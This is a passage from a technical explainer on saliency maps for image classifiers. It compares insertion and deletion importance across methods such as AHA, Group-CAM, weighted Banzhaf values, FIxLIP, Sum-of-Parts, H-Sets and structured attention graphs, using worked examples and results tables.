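where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold t_k sets the size of the mask. Lowering it raises the mask's value at every pixel, so each larger mask contains the smaller ones.

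The insertion loss L_I rewards high scores when only the masked-in pixels are visible, and the deletion loss L_D penalises high scores when those pixels are missing:

$$L_I = -\sum_k f(m_k) \qquad L_D = \sum_k f(1 - m_k) \qquad L_{I+D} = L_I + L_D$$

Here f(m) is the classifier's raw score for the class when mask m determines what is visible. Each step of the combined loss applies the same equal-weight rule, this time to 20 regions that must be nested. Nesting keeps the map easy to read as a ranking, but the map can't represent cases where the best small region isn't part of the best larger one.

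Singh and Namboodiri tested the combined loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. To measure the areas, they filled removed pixels with the noisy average of neighbouring pixels that Rong and colleagues introduced. These are some of the results for a VGG16 network on MNIST:

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
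| Saliency-as-Schedule | 0.808 | 0.259 | 0.549 |
| Gradient | 0.827 | 0.285 | 0.542 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.899 | 0.512 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.580 | −0.025 |

Saliency-as-Schedule and the plain gradient have almost the same difference between insertion and deletion areas, but the gradient is better at insertion and Saliency-as-Schedule at deletion. Integrated Gradients has by far the best insertion area and one of the worst deletion areas.

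On both CIFAR datasets, Saliency-as-Schedule did best in both directions, for VGG16 and for a small ResNet. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, its insertion area was 0.677 and its deletion area 0.151, compared with 0.574 and 0.183 for the next best method. This is partly expected, because the method optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures, although with a different replacement. The results are all for the combined loss, so they don't show how much the compromise worsens each score. Finding that out would require a comparison with maps optimised for insertion alone and for deletion alone.

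### Learning to rank

Saliency-as-Schedule optimises a new map for every picture. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, instead train a second network, which then produces a map for any picture in a single pass. It learns directly from the insertion and deletion areas, by minimising

$$\lambda_{\text{del}} \cdot \text{deletion area} - \lambda_{\text{ins}} \cdot \text{insertion area}$$

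with both weights set to 1.

The areas are hard to train on because they depend only on the order of the regions. A small change to the map usually leaves that order, and therefore the areas, unchanged, so the network can't learn from them how to improve. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft ranking, in which a region can partly occupy several places. If two regions have almost equal values, 60% of one and 40% of the other might share first place. The mask for the top region then shows a mixture of the two, and a small change to the map shifts the mixture slightly, which changes the score.

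The method computes the soft ranking by comparing each region's value with evenly spaced target values, one for each place in the ranking. It then adds random noise and rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table until each sums to 1. It also varies the size and position of the regions during training so that the network doesn't adapt to one grid.

They tested the method, called AHA, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements. For the class that a ViT-B/16 transformer predicted, some of the results were:

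| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference | Seconds per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS, which drops sets of tokens | 0.638 | 0.142 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| MDA, which optimises both areas for each picture | 0.611 | 0.156 | 0.456 | 13.645 |

Without refinement, AHA was slightly better than TIS at deletion and worse at insertion. Refinement, which adjusts the second network to each picture using the same loss, improved AHA in both directions. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, refined AHA had a larger difference than TIS (0.482 against 0.439), but TIS was still slightly better at insertion.

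These results show that better optimisation can improve both directions at once, at least on average, but not that one ranking can be the best possible for both. The method also needs new training for each classifier, and Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that both areas are imperfect proxies for an explanation's quality.

### Insertion area minus deletion area

The difference in the last two tables is often used to compare maps with a single number. Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021) call it the over-all score in *Group-CAM*. Blücher and colleagues found that subtracting the areas has the advantage of cancelling the result of a random order, which depends on how harsh the replacement is.

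The score loses information about direction. Zhang and colleagues report these results for a VGG19 network on ImageNet, in percent:

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group-CAM | 56.8 | 12.3 | 44.5 |
| Score-CAM | 55.1 | 11.5 | 43.6 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 11.7 | 42.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.5 | 13.3 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.0 | 14.8 | 35.2 |
| XRAI | 43.1 | 15.8 | 27.3 |

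Group-CAM has the best total but only the third-best deletion area, so Score-CAM is the best choice from this list for someone who wants a map for deletion. (According to the paper's text, only XRAI beats Group-CAM at deletion, but XRAI has the worst deletion area in the table.)

Subtracting the areas doesn't give them equal influence either. The insertion areas in the table range over 13.7 points and the deletion areas over only 4.3, so the total mostly reflects insertion. Insertion also dominated the total when Zhang and colleagues tuned their method, which sorts a network's internal features into groups. Going from 1 group to 256 raised the insertion area by 4.1 points, which improved the total by about 4 points even though the deletion area got slightly worse, by 0.07 points.

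In the earlier three-patch picture, with a seal in a, another in b, and ice in c, the order a, c, b is the best for insertion. But its insertion and deletion areas are both 0.70, so its total is zero, no better than a random order. The order c, a, b has a higher total because its insertion area is only 0.07 worse, while its deletion area is 0.13 better. The order a, c, b would score higher than c, a, b only if insertion counted more than twice as much as deletion.

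### Between sufficiency and necessity

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* makes the weight an explicit choice. It first measures how far a region S falls short in each direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}} = |v(N) - v(S)| \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}} = |v(N \setminus S) - v(\varnothing)|$$

A region is ε-sufficient if showing it alone gives a score within ε of the full picture's. It is ε-necessary if removing it brings the score within ε of the blank picture's. Kelly and Chockler instead call a region necessary if removing it changes the top class.

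The method then looks for a region, up to a chosen size, that minimises

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}$$

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at α = 0 only necessity does.

A small value of this objective limits both Δ_suf and Δ_nec. Suppose a region has the value ε, and α is strictly between 0 and 1. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the total, which means αΔ_suf ≤ ε and (1 − α)Δ_nec ≤ ε. Dividing by the weights gives Δ_suf ≤ ε/α and Δ_nec ≤ ε/(1 − α), so the region is ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary.

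With ε = 0.06 and α = 0.5, both shortfalls are at most 0.12. With α = 0.9, the sufficiency shortfall is at most 0.07, but the necessity shortfall could be as large as 0.60. A good score on an objective weighted heavily toward one direction can therefore give almost no information about the other.

If v(S) is no higher than v(N), and v(N∖S) is no lower than v(∅), we can rewrite the objective as

$$\big[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\big] - \big[\alpha I + (1 - \alpha) D\big]$$

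Minimising it then means maximising a weighted average of insertion and deletion importance. At α = 0.5, this average is the region's Shapley value in a game with two players, the region and the rest of the picture. The paper proves a related lower bound on the Shapley value and states it for any α, but the bound can fail unless α = 0.5. At α = 1, for instance, a region that suffices alone but changes nothing when removed would need a Shapley value equal to the whole score difference, but its actual value is half that.

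In the three-patch picture, a search for a single patch selects a seal if α is above 2/3 and the ice if it is below. A search for two patches selects one seal and the ice if α is above 1/3, and both seals if it is below. The search evaluates whole regions, so it can select one seal without the other, which a map that gives both seals the same number can't do. But the best region depends on both α and the size limit, so each search gives a region for one setting rather than a ranking.

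#### How large the region has to be

The paper also bounds the size of a region that satisfies both requirements. Suppose one region of τ₁ patches is ε-sufficient and remains so whatever patches we add, and another of τ₂ patches is ε-necessary and likewise remains so. If ε is less than half the difference between the full and blank scores, then some region has an objective of at most ε and contains at least max(τ₁, τ₂) patches but fewer than τ₁ + τ₂.

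The union of the two regions is both ε-sufficient and ε-necessary because it contains each of them. It is at least as large as either region, but smaller than their combined sizes because the two must overlap, for much the same reason that sufficient and destroying regions must. If they didn't overlap, removing the necessary region would give a score within ε of both the full and the blank score, which is impossible because those scores are more than 2ε apart.

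The union of a 5-patch sufficient region and a 12-patch necessary region has between 12 and 16 patches. If the sufficient region lies inside the necessary one, the union is the necessary region. The theorem doesn't rule out smaller regions with an equally low objective. Its assumption fails for photographs such as the ladybug, where adding pixels changes the class.

#### Brain scans and smiles

One experiment used a ResNet18 that detects bleeding in brain CT scans, with masks optimised for α = 0, 0.5 and 1. In the example scans, the sufficient masks covered one or two haemorrhages but never all. The masks for α = 0.5 were nearly identical to the necessary masks, which covered at least part of every haemorrhage.

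As in the example with two seals, the compromise map here answered the deletion question but not the insertion question. A doctor who saw only this map would know where the evidence is, but not that a single haemorrhage was enough for the network to make its prediction.

The scans also show why the blank score matters. Removing all the haemorrhages in one scan lowered the network's score to about 0.64, the same as its score for the average image used as the replacement. The haemorrhages are therefore fully necessary by the paper's definition, yet with a cut-off of 0.5 the network would still classify the scan as containing a haemorrhage.

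The paper compared the optimised masks with maps from Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Grad-CAM and h-Shap on 20 scans. Many of these maps contained small sufficient regions, but none identified necessary ones. A map from a standard method can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing the region it highlights.

The other image experiment used a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities with about 94% accuracy. The sufficient masks covered only the mouth. When a generative model filled in the mouth from the rest of the face, it kept producing smiles, so the mouth alone wasn't necessary. The necessary masks also covered features such as the dimples and eyes. When all of these were removed, half of the generated faces no longer smiled.

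Much of this redundancy could come from the generator, which may paint a smiling mouth because the dimples are visible, just as the generator in the polar bear example always paints snow around the bear. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the network itself uses the dimples.

### Showing each other patch with probability p

A map can also weigh the directions by how much of the picture is visible when it measures a patch. For the weighted Banzhaf value, we show each of the other patches independently with probability p and average the gain from adding patch i:

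$$\beta_i(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^{|S|} (1 - p)^{n - 1 - |S|} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The value is the patch's insertion importance at p = 0, where every other patch is hidden, and its deletion importance at p = 1, where every other patch is visible.

In the three-patch picture, seal a adds 0.6 if seal b is hidden and nothing if it is visible. Since b is hidden with probability 1 − p, a's value is 0.6(1 − p). The ice always adds 0.4, so a ranks above c when p is below 1/3 and below it when p is higher:

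| p | a | b | c | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The full picture scores 1.0 and the blank one 0, so the values add up to the difference between them only at p = 0.5. Shapley values always add up to this difference, whereas weighted Banzhaf values lack this guarantee but allow a choice of p.

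Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, also derive the value by finding the additive function that best fits the scores of all the partial pictures, weighting each picture by its probability of appearing. The function's coefficients are the weighted Banzhaf values. A map for p = 0.8 is therefore the additive map with the smallest average squared error on pictures in which each patch has an 80% chance of being visible, provided we also fit a constant.

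The Shapley value is the average of β(p) over all p from 0 to 1. For seal a, the average of 0.6(1 − p) is 0.3. If each interaction involves at most two patches, the weighted Banzhaf value equals (1 − p)I + pD, so 1 − p plays the same role for a patch as α does in the search for a region.

When three or more patches interact, a patch can have importance at intermediate values of p even if it has none by insertion (p = 0) or deletion (p = 1). In the earlier example, where the score is 1 when at least two of three patches are visible, each patch has zero importance by both insertion and deletion. Its weighted Banzhaf value is 2p(1 − p), the probability that exactly one of the other two is visible, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5.

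On a fine grid, even a value of p near 1 can be far from deletion. With 196 patches and p = 0.9, about 20 of the other 195 patches are hidden on average, and the chance that all of them are visible is roughly one in a billion. At p = 0.5, about 95% of the weight goes to pictures that show between 84 and 111 of the other patches.

As with the Shapley value, we can't recover the two importances from this single number, even if we know p. At p = 0.5, seal a gets the same value as a patch with an importance of 0.3 in both directions.

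### Choosing the weight

The intended use sometimes determines which measure to choose. If obstructions usually leave about 70% of an object visible to a camera, then p = 0.7 describes the pictures its classifier will receive, though real obstructions cover neighbouring patches together instead of independently. If the question is whether covering one patch of an otherwise complete photograph would change the score, deletion importance measures this directly, so no compromise is needed.

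In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They argue that heavily masked pictures become unrecognisable and unlike the training data, which is a reason to trust them less and choose p above 0.5.

They tested p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on 1,000 pairs of pictures and captions. Explanations with p = 0.7 were more accurate when less than half of the input was missing, and explanations with p = 0.3 were more accurate when more than half was missing. This supports matching p to the amount of masking that matters to the user. However, their explanations also include a number for each pair of patches or words, so the result may not fully apply to ordinary maps.

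*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) learns its weights from data. It averages a feature's gain separately for each number of other features present, then combines these averages using the learned weights, whereas the Shapley value weights them equally. On several datasets, its top-ranked features reproduced the model's predictions better than the Shapley value's top-ranked features did.

Kwon and Zou judge a ranking by revealing features in order and adding up how far the prediction is from the original at each step. This is an insertion test, so weights chosen to do well on it may not do well on a deletion test. Anyone who learns the weights this way still has to choose between the two directions when choosing the test.

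Even for an insertion test, the best weight may not be the one closest to insertion. With p below 1/3, the weighted Banzhaf value ranks both seals ahead of the ice, and the errors after one, two and three patches are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, for a total of 0.8. With p above 1/3, the ice comes first, and the errors are 0.6, 0 and 0, for a total of 0.6. The higher p does better on the insertion test because the lower one puts the redundant second seal in second place. The best order, a, c, b, has a total of 0.4, but no p produces it because the two seals always get equal scores.

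When we have no basis for choosing the weight, we can check how much the choice matters. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, this depended on the size of the set. For a regression model with ten features, the best sets of three features changed steadily as α rose from 0 to 1, while the best sets of nine changed little until α passed 0.8. For a map based on the weighted Banzhaf value, we can similarly report the range of p over which the ranking stays the same. In the three-patch picture, the ranking at p = 0.5 holds for every p above 1/3, so someone whose pictures are mostly hidden would know not to rely on it.

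## Representations that keep both directions

The simplest way to keep both directions is to report two numbers for a group: its insertion importance and its deletion importance. If we call each number high or low, there are four cases:

| Insertion | Deletion | What this means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | high | The group is enough alone, and the rest can't replace it | the snow, for a classifier that responds only to snow |
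| high | low | The group is enough alone, but so is the rest | one of two seals |
| low | high | The group and the rest need each other | either patch, when the classifier needs both |
| low | low | The group changes little in an empty picture or a full one | the ear of a dog whose body and snout are visible |

The last case doesn't prove that a group is irrelevant. In the earlier dog example, the ear matters a lot when something covers the body.

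The labels also depend on a cut-off. The snow in the polar bear picture has an importance of 0.10 when inserted and 0.30 when removed, so it matters only when removed if the cut-off is 0.20, but in both directions if the cut-off is 0.05. Reporting the numbers is therefore better than reporting the labels.

### The either/both rule

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) uses a similar classification for models that answer questions from two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. The method runs the model on both inputs together and on each one separately, then checks which inputs reproduce the joint answer on their own. If only one does, that input was decisive. If each does, the label is EITHER, and if neither does, the label is BOTH.

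We can translate this into importances by scoring the model 1 when it gives its joint answer and 0 otherwise. We assume for now that it wouldn't give that answer with no input.

| Label | Insertion, deletion importance of A | Insertion, deletion importance of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decisive | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B decisive | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| EITHER | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| BOTH | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each label therefore corresponds to one of the four cases for A. But the rule doesn't include a run without any input, so it can't test the assumption. A model that answers "even" to every question about whether a function is even or odd would get the label EITHER, although neither input affects its answer.

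Javadov and colleagues also asked ten vision–language models what they would have answered from each input alone, and compared the resulting labels with those from actual runs:

| Task | Label | Share according to the models | Share in actual runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| film genres from a plot summary and a poster | BOTH | 14.3% | 38% |
| function parity from text and an image | EITHER | 92.6% | 80.9% |
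| maximum flow in a network from text and an image | EITHER | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| driving questions from two sets of camera views | EITHER | 41.3% | 59.3% |

On all four tasks, the models' own accounts implied BOTH too rarely. The accounts and the runs used different prompts, but Javadov and colleagues varied the prompts and report the smaller of the gaps they found. Asking a model which input it needed is therefore a poor substitute for removing the input.

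### Why two maps still fail for larger groups

Instead of choosing groups in advance, we could draw one map of insertion importance and another of deletion importance. On a grid of 196 patches, this takes 394 runs, with one for each patch alone, one for each patch removed, one for the full picture and one for the blank picture. Both maps are exact for individual patches.

The insertion and deletion maps aren't exact for groups. In the three-patch picture, the score is 0.6 if at least one of the seals a and b is visible, plus 0.4 if the ice c is visible. The insertion map gives a, b and c the values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the deletion map gives them 0, 0 and 0.4. For the two seals together, the insertion values add up to 1.2 and the deletion values to 0. The correct importance is 0.6 in both directions, so both maps are wrong even though this group has no insertion–deletion gap.

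The error grows with the number of redundant patches. If any one of ten patches of fur is enough to raise the score by 0.8, the insertion map adds up to 8 for the whole animal and the deletion map adds up to 0. MoXI's two maps avoid this error for the groups MoXI builds, because it selects each patch taking the earlier ones into account, but they don't give the importance of any other group.

### A number for each pair

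The two maps lack a number for how a and b interact. If a, b and c are 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, we can write the score as

$$v = 0.6a + 0.6b - 0.6ab + 0.4c$$

These are the same terms as in Hama and colleagues' split of the score. In general, suppose that each patch i has a number e_i and each pair has a number e_ij, and that these reproduce the score of every masked picture. Then

$$\text{insertion: } \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\text{pairs inside } S} e_{ij} \qquad \text{deletion: } \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\text{pairs touching } S} e_{ij}$$

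Inserting a group completes only the pairs that lie entirely inside it. Removing the group from the full picture breaks every pair that has at least one member in it. For the three-patch picture, this gives the correct value for every group:

| Group | Insertion importance | Deletion importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a (or b) | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 |
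| a and c (or b and c) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| all three | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formulas also explain the errors of the two maps. Summing an insertion map over a group's pixels leaves out the pairs inside the group, while summing a deletion map counts them twice.

The compromise maps from the previous section can be computed from the same numbers. Baniecki and colleagues prove that a patch's weighted Banzhaf value in such a pairwise model is e_i plus p times the sum of its pair terms.

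The drawback is the number of terms, since a grid of 196 patches has 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 pairs. If no larger interactions exist, we could work out every term with 19,307 runs on pictures that show at most two patches. But those pictures are almost blank, and classifiers may behave strangely on them, so it is usually better to fit the terms to pictures with more patches visible.

Leaving out distant pairs would reduce the computation, though it isn't clearly safe. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pixels on two datasets of small pictures. Pixels on an object's edge interacted more with nearby pixels of the object than with nearby pixels outside it, but this difference disappeared at longer distances. The measure gives only the size of an interaction, so it can't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

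Pairwise terms also stop being exact when three or more patches interact. Suppose the score is 1 if all three patches are visible and 0 otherwise. The pairwise model with the smallest squared error over all eight masked pictures is

$$\hat{v} = 0.125 - 0.25(a + b + c) + 0.5(ab + ac + bc)$$

It is off by 0.125 on every score, so it can be off by up to 0.25 on an importance. For a single patch, it gives an insertion importance of −0.25 instead of 0 and a deletion importance of 0.75 instead of 1. This is much better than the best additive map, whose largest error is 2/3. But someone who reads the −0.25 literally would think each patch counts against the class, although no patch lowers the score.

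### FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues' FIxLIP method fits a pairwise model to CLIP and similar networks. The players are the picture's patches and the caption's tokens (words or parts of words). FIxLIP hides players at random, leaving each visible with probability p, and chooses the model's coefficients to best reproduce the network's scores.

With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP can reduce this number by ranking the tokens individually and keeping the top 72, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or by keeping only the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a text token.

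CLIP's design reduces the computation further, because it encodes the picture and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. Encoding 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions therefore takes 2,000 encodings but gives a million scores. These scores share pictures and captions, so they contain less information than a million independent ones. For the same number of scores, reusing the encodings this way cut the time spent running the network by a factor of more than 20, and the time for the whole explanation by a factor of about 5. The main experiments used a budget of about 2.1 million scores.

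With pair terms, a model can choose a new group at each step of an insertion or deletion curve. In the three-patch picture, it can delete only the ice at the first step and only the two seals at the second, whereas a ranking would have to keep the ice deleted. On 1,000 pictures with captions, FIxLIP had a larger area between the insertion and deletion curves than Grad-ECLIP, which gives one number per token, and XCLIP, which scores only patch–text pairs. FIxLIP's accuracy fell as the number of tokens increased.

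Another test combined four pictures into one and used captions that named between one and four objects. It checked whether an explanation linked each word to the right part of the picture, with 0.25 as the score for random numbers:

| Method | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
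| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

A single number per token can't link a particular word to a particular region, so this test favours pairwise methods by design. XCLIP was best at finding the right pairs when there were several objects, but it did badly on the insertion and deletion curves, which test how well an explanation reproduces the model's scores. Baniecki and colleagues think it did badly on the curves because it has no numbers for single tokens or for pairs within the picture or within the caption.

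The pairs can reveal mistakes that a heat map wouldn't show. In one example, the largest pair term linked the text token "doll" to a patch showing the word "dollar". Separate heat maps for the picture and the caption could highlight both the patch and the token, but not the connection the network had made between them.

### Terms for larger groups

We can remove the remaining error by adding terms for groups of three or more patches. As before, insertion counts the terms whose patches all lie inside S, and deletion counts the terms with at least one patch in S. You et al. prove that a score made of m such terms needs at most m groups to get every insertion and deletion importance right. If a classifier needs all four patches of a picture, one group containing all four, with the number 1, is enough.

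However, the list of terms can become very long when patches are redundant. If any one of ten patches is enough, writing the score with products takes 1,023 terms. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) avoids this by using two kinds of term. An AND term contributes when all of its patches are visible, and an OR term contributes when at least one is. The ten patches then need one OR term, and the three-patch picture needs two terms instead of four: 0.6 for "a or b" and 0.4 for c.

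The two kinds of term count in opposite ways:

| Kind of term | Counts towards the insertion importance of S if | Counts towards the deletion importance of S if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | S contains all of its patches | S contains at least one |
| OR | S contains at least one of its patches | S contains all of them |

A positive AND term with pixels both inside and outside the group adds to the gap, while a positive OR term of this kind subtracts from it.

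Together, AND and OR terms can reproduce the score of every masked picture. A score can be divided between them in many ways, and Zheng and colleagues look for the division whose terms have the smallest total size. The exact calculation requires running the model on every masked picture, which takes 1,024 runs for ten regions and is infeasible for 196 patches.

Zheng and colleagues also define an attribution for a group, using only the terms that contain the whole group. If two patches each add 0.5 independently, their attribution as a pair is 0, although inserting or removing both changes the score by 1. The attribution also depends on how we write the score. The two seals get 0.6 from the OR term, but −0.6 if we use only products. The attribution is more useful for checking whether some patches act as a unit than for measuring their importance.

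### Groups that a network learns

You and colleagues use their result about groups to motivate Sum-of-Parts, a system built around an existing classifier. It works like this:

1. A trained component chooses up to 20 groups, each covering 20% of the picture's patches. Groups can overlap.
2. The original classifier, which stays unchanged, scores each group with everything else hidden.
3. Another trained component gives each group a weight, often zero.
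4. The prediction is the weighted sum of the groups' scores.

The weighted scores add up exactly to the prediction, so we know how much each group contributed to it. But the prediction comes from Sum-of-Parts, not the original classifier. On ImageNet-S, a set of pictures with outlined objects, the original classifier was wrong on 9.7% of pictures and Sum-of-Parts on 26.7%. The next best alternative, which classifies each picture from the top 20% of a SHAP map, was wrong on 30.6%. Performance levelled off at five groups, and using two groups instead of five raised the error rate by 6 percentage points.

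The theorem about zero error doesn't apply to the trained system. In the theorem, a group contributes nothing once any of its patches is missing, but the classifier in Sum-of-Parts still scores the remaining patches, and that score might hardly change. The components that choose and weight the groups also take the whole picture as input, so masking part of it could change the groups and weights. To measure a region's importance by both insertion and removal, we would still have to run the system with the region shown alone and with it removed.

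The shapes of the groups could also reveal the class, as the outline of a mask can. A convolutional network trained on the group masks alone was right 0.10% of the time, no better than guessing. You et al. take this as evidence that the groups don't reveal the class. However, a simple linear model reached 2.62%, so the masks may contain a little information about it.

The groups can help with debugging. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups' content when Sum-of-Parts was right and 57.3% when it was wrong, which suggests that it relied more on the background when it made mistakes.

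### H-Sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) searches for pixels that interact in an existing classifier. It starts from a pixel that Integrated Gradients ranks as important and calculates second derivatives, which measure how changing one pixel alters the effect of changing another. If the second derivative for two pixels exceeds a threshold, the method puts them in the same set. It then repeats the search from the newly added pixels until the set has 2,000 pixels. A segmentation tool, Segment Anything, helps spread the starting points over different regions. The method finds five sets per picture and scores each using gradients along a path from a baseline to the picture.

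They tested the resulting maps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the noisy average of their neighbours. A higher removal score means that accuracy fell faster:

| Network | Removal score: H-Sets | MoXI | Integrated Gradients | Seconds per picture: H-Sets | MoXI | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 23.6 | 20.5 | 0.13 |
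| ResNet | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 0.19 |
| DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 0.25 |
| MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 46.5 | 10.0 | 0.09 |

H-Sets does best on every network, but the test covers only removal. Using one set instead of five lowered the score by at most 0.02, so these results give little reason to think that finding several sets matters.

The method is also better suited to synergy than to redundancy. In the formula for the three-patch picture, the second derivative for the two seals is −0.6, so H-Sets wouldn't link them, because it accepts only values above a positive threshold. Its scores must also be superadditive, meaning that two non-overlapping sets together score at least the sum of their individual scores. The seals' insertion importances break this rule, because the two together score 0.6, which is less than 0.6 + 0.6. H-Sets can therefore help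 find groups worth testing, but it doesn't measure their removal and insertion importances. Mehrotra and colleagues also say that extending the method to vision transformers is difficult.

### Structured attention graphs

A structured attention graph shows several sufficient regions of one picture. *One Explanation is Not Enough* introduced these graphs after finding an average of 1.9 sufficient regions per picture when the regions couldn't overlap, and 4.5 when they could share one patch.

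To build a graph, the researchers choose three sufficient regions with as little overlap as possible and place them at the top. Below each one, they show every version of it with one patch removed, together with the classifier's confidence. They continue removing patches but stop wherever the confidence falls below 40%. If removing one patch cuts the confidence from 90% to 45% and removing another cuts it only to 85%, a reader can see that the first patch matters more within that region.

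*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) proposes comparing networks by counting the smaller regions in their graphs. A graph has few of them if the network needs every patch of a sufficient region, because its confidence collapses as soon as one is missing, and many if each patch adds some evidence, because the confidence then falls gradually.

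All of these pictures show a small region against an empty background. A graph therefore contains insertion scores, and the removals in it start from a sufficient region instead of the full picture. We can sometimes work out what removing a region from the full picture would do. In the earlier example, the classifier outputs "seal" if it sees A, or B and C together. If the graph shows both {A} and {B, C}, a reader can tell that removing A leaves enough evidence. But if {B, C} is missing because it wasn't found in the search, the reader would wrongly expect the prediction to fail. The inference also holds only if adding more of the picture never changes the class, which isn't always true.

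#### Can people use the graphs?

The researchers tested this with 60 engineering students, divided into three groups. Each student answered ten questions about which of two partly covered pictures the classifier would be more confident about, first without an explanation and then with one:

| Explanation | Average number correct out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS map | 5.4 |
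| Grad-CAM map | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so the two saliency maps made the answers slightly worse, though not significantly. The paper suggests that the maps led people to focus on a single explanation.

Students who used the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With the saliency maps, confidence was about the same in both cases. The graphs took longer to read.

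Part of the advantage came from letting students click on one of the two pictures to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores were significantly lower without this feature, but still significantly higher than with either saliency map. Scores also fell when students could use the feature but saw only the sufficient regions, without the smaller regions below them that show how the confidence changes as patches are removed.

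This is good evidence that people can use more than one number per patch. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because the study used only ten pictures from ten classes, and its questions closely matched what the graphs show. None of the questions covered what would happen after removing one region from an otherwise complete picture.

### Recovery, cost and readability

| Representation | What it recovers | Cost | Evidence from readers |
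| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two numbers for a chosen group | both importances of that group | two runs per group, plus the full and blank pictures | none |
| two maps | both importances of each patch | 394 runs for 196 patches | none |
| pairwise terms, as in FIxLIP | both importances of every group, if interactions involve at most two patches | 19,110 pair terms for 196 patches | none for FIxLIP |
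| AND and OR terms | both importances of every group | 2ⁿ runs for n regions | none for pictures |
| Sum-of-Parts | how much each of up to 20 groups adds to a new system's prediction | training, then 20 runs per picture | no clear winner |
| H-Sets | five groups with one score each | 16–46 seconds per picture | none |
| structured attention graph | three sufficient regions and the scores of their parts | up to 225 runs per step of the widest search | 8.6 out of 10 correct |

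The entry for Sum-of-Parts comes from a test in which online workers saw one picture with groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Three workers judged each of 100 examples, and the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. Baniecki and colleagues recommend future work on FIxLIP's usability. They also cite a user study of another tool, MultiViz, as evidence that people need to see pairwise terms to understand models that combine pictures and text.

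The representations that recover the most are the hardest to show. Nobody can read 19,110 pair terms, so a person would need a tool that calculates the two importances of any region they select. For a few regions, running the classifier is simpler and avoids the error of the pairwise fit.

A structured attention graph is a good starting point for someone who doesn't yet know which regions to ask about, and adding the missing direction would take little compute. Each entry already contains v(S), so one more run with S removed from the full picture gives v(N∖S), and the full and blank scores are the same for every entry. The entry for one seal's face would then show that the face is enough for the answer "seal", and that the answer stays the same without it.
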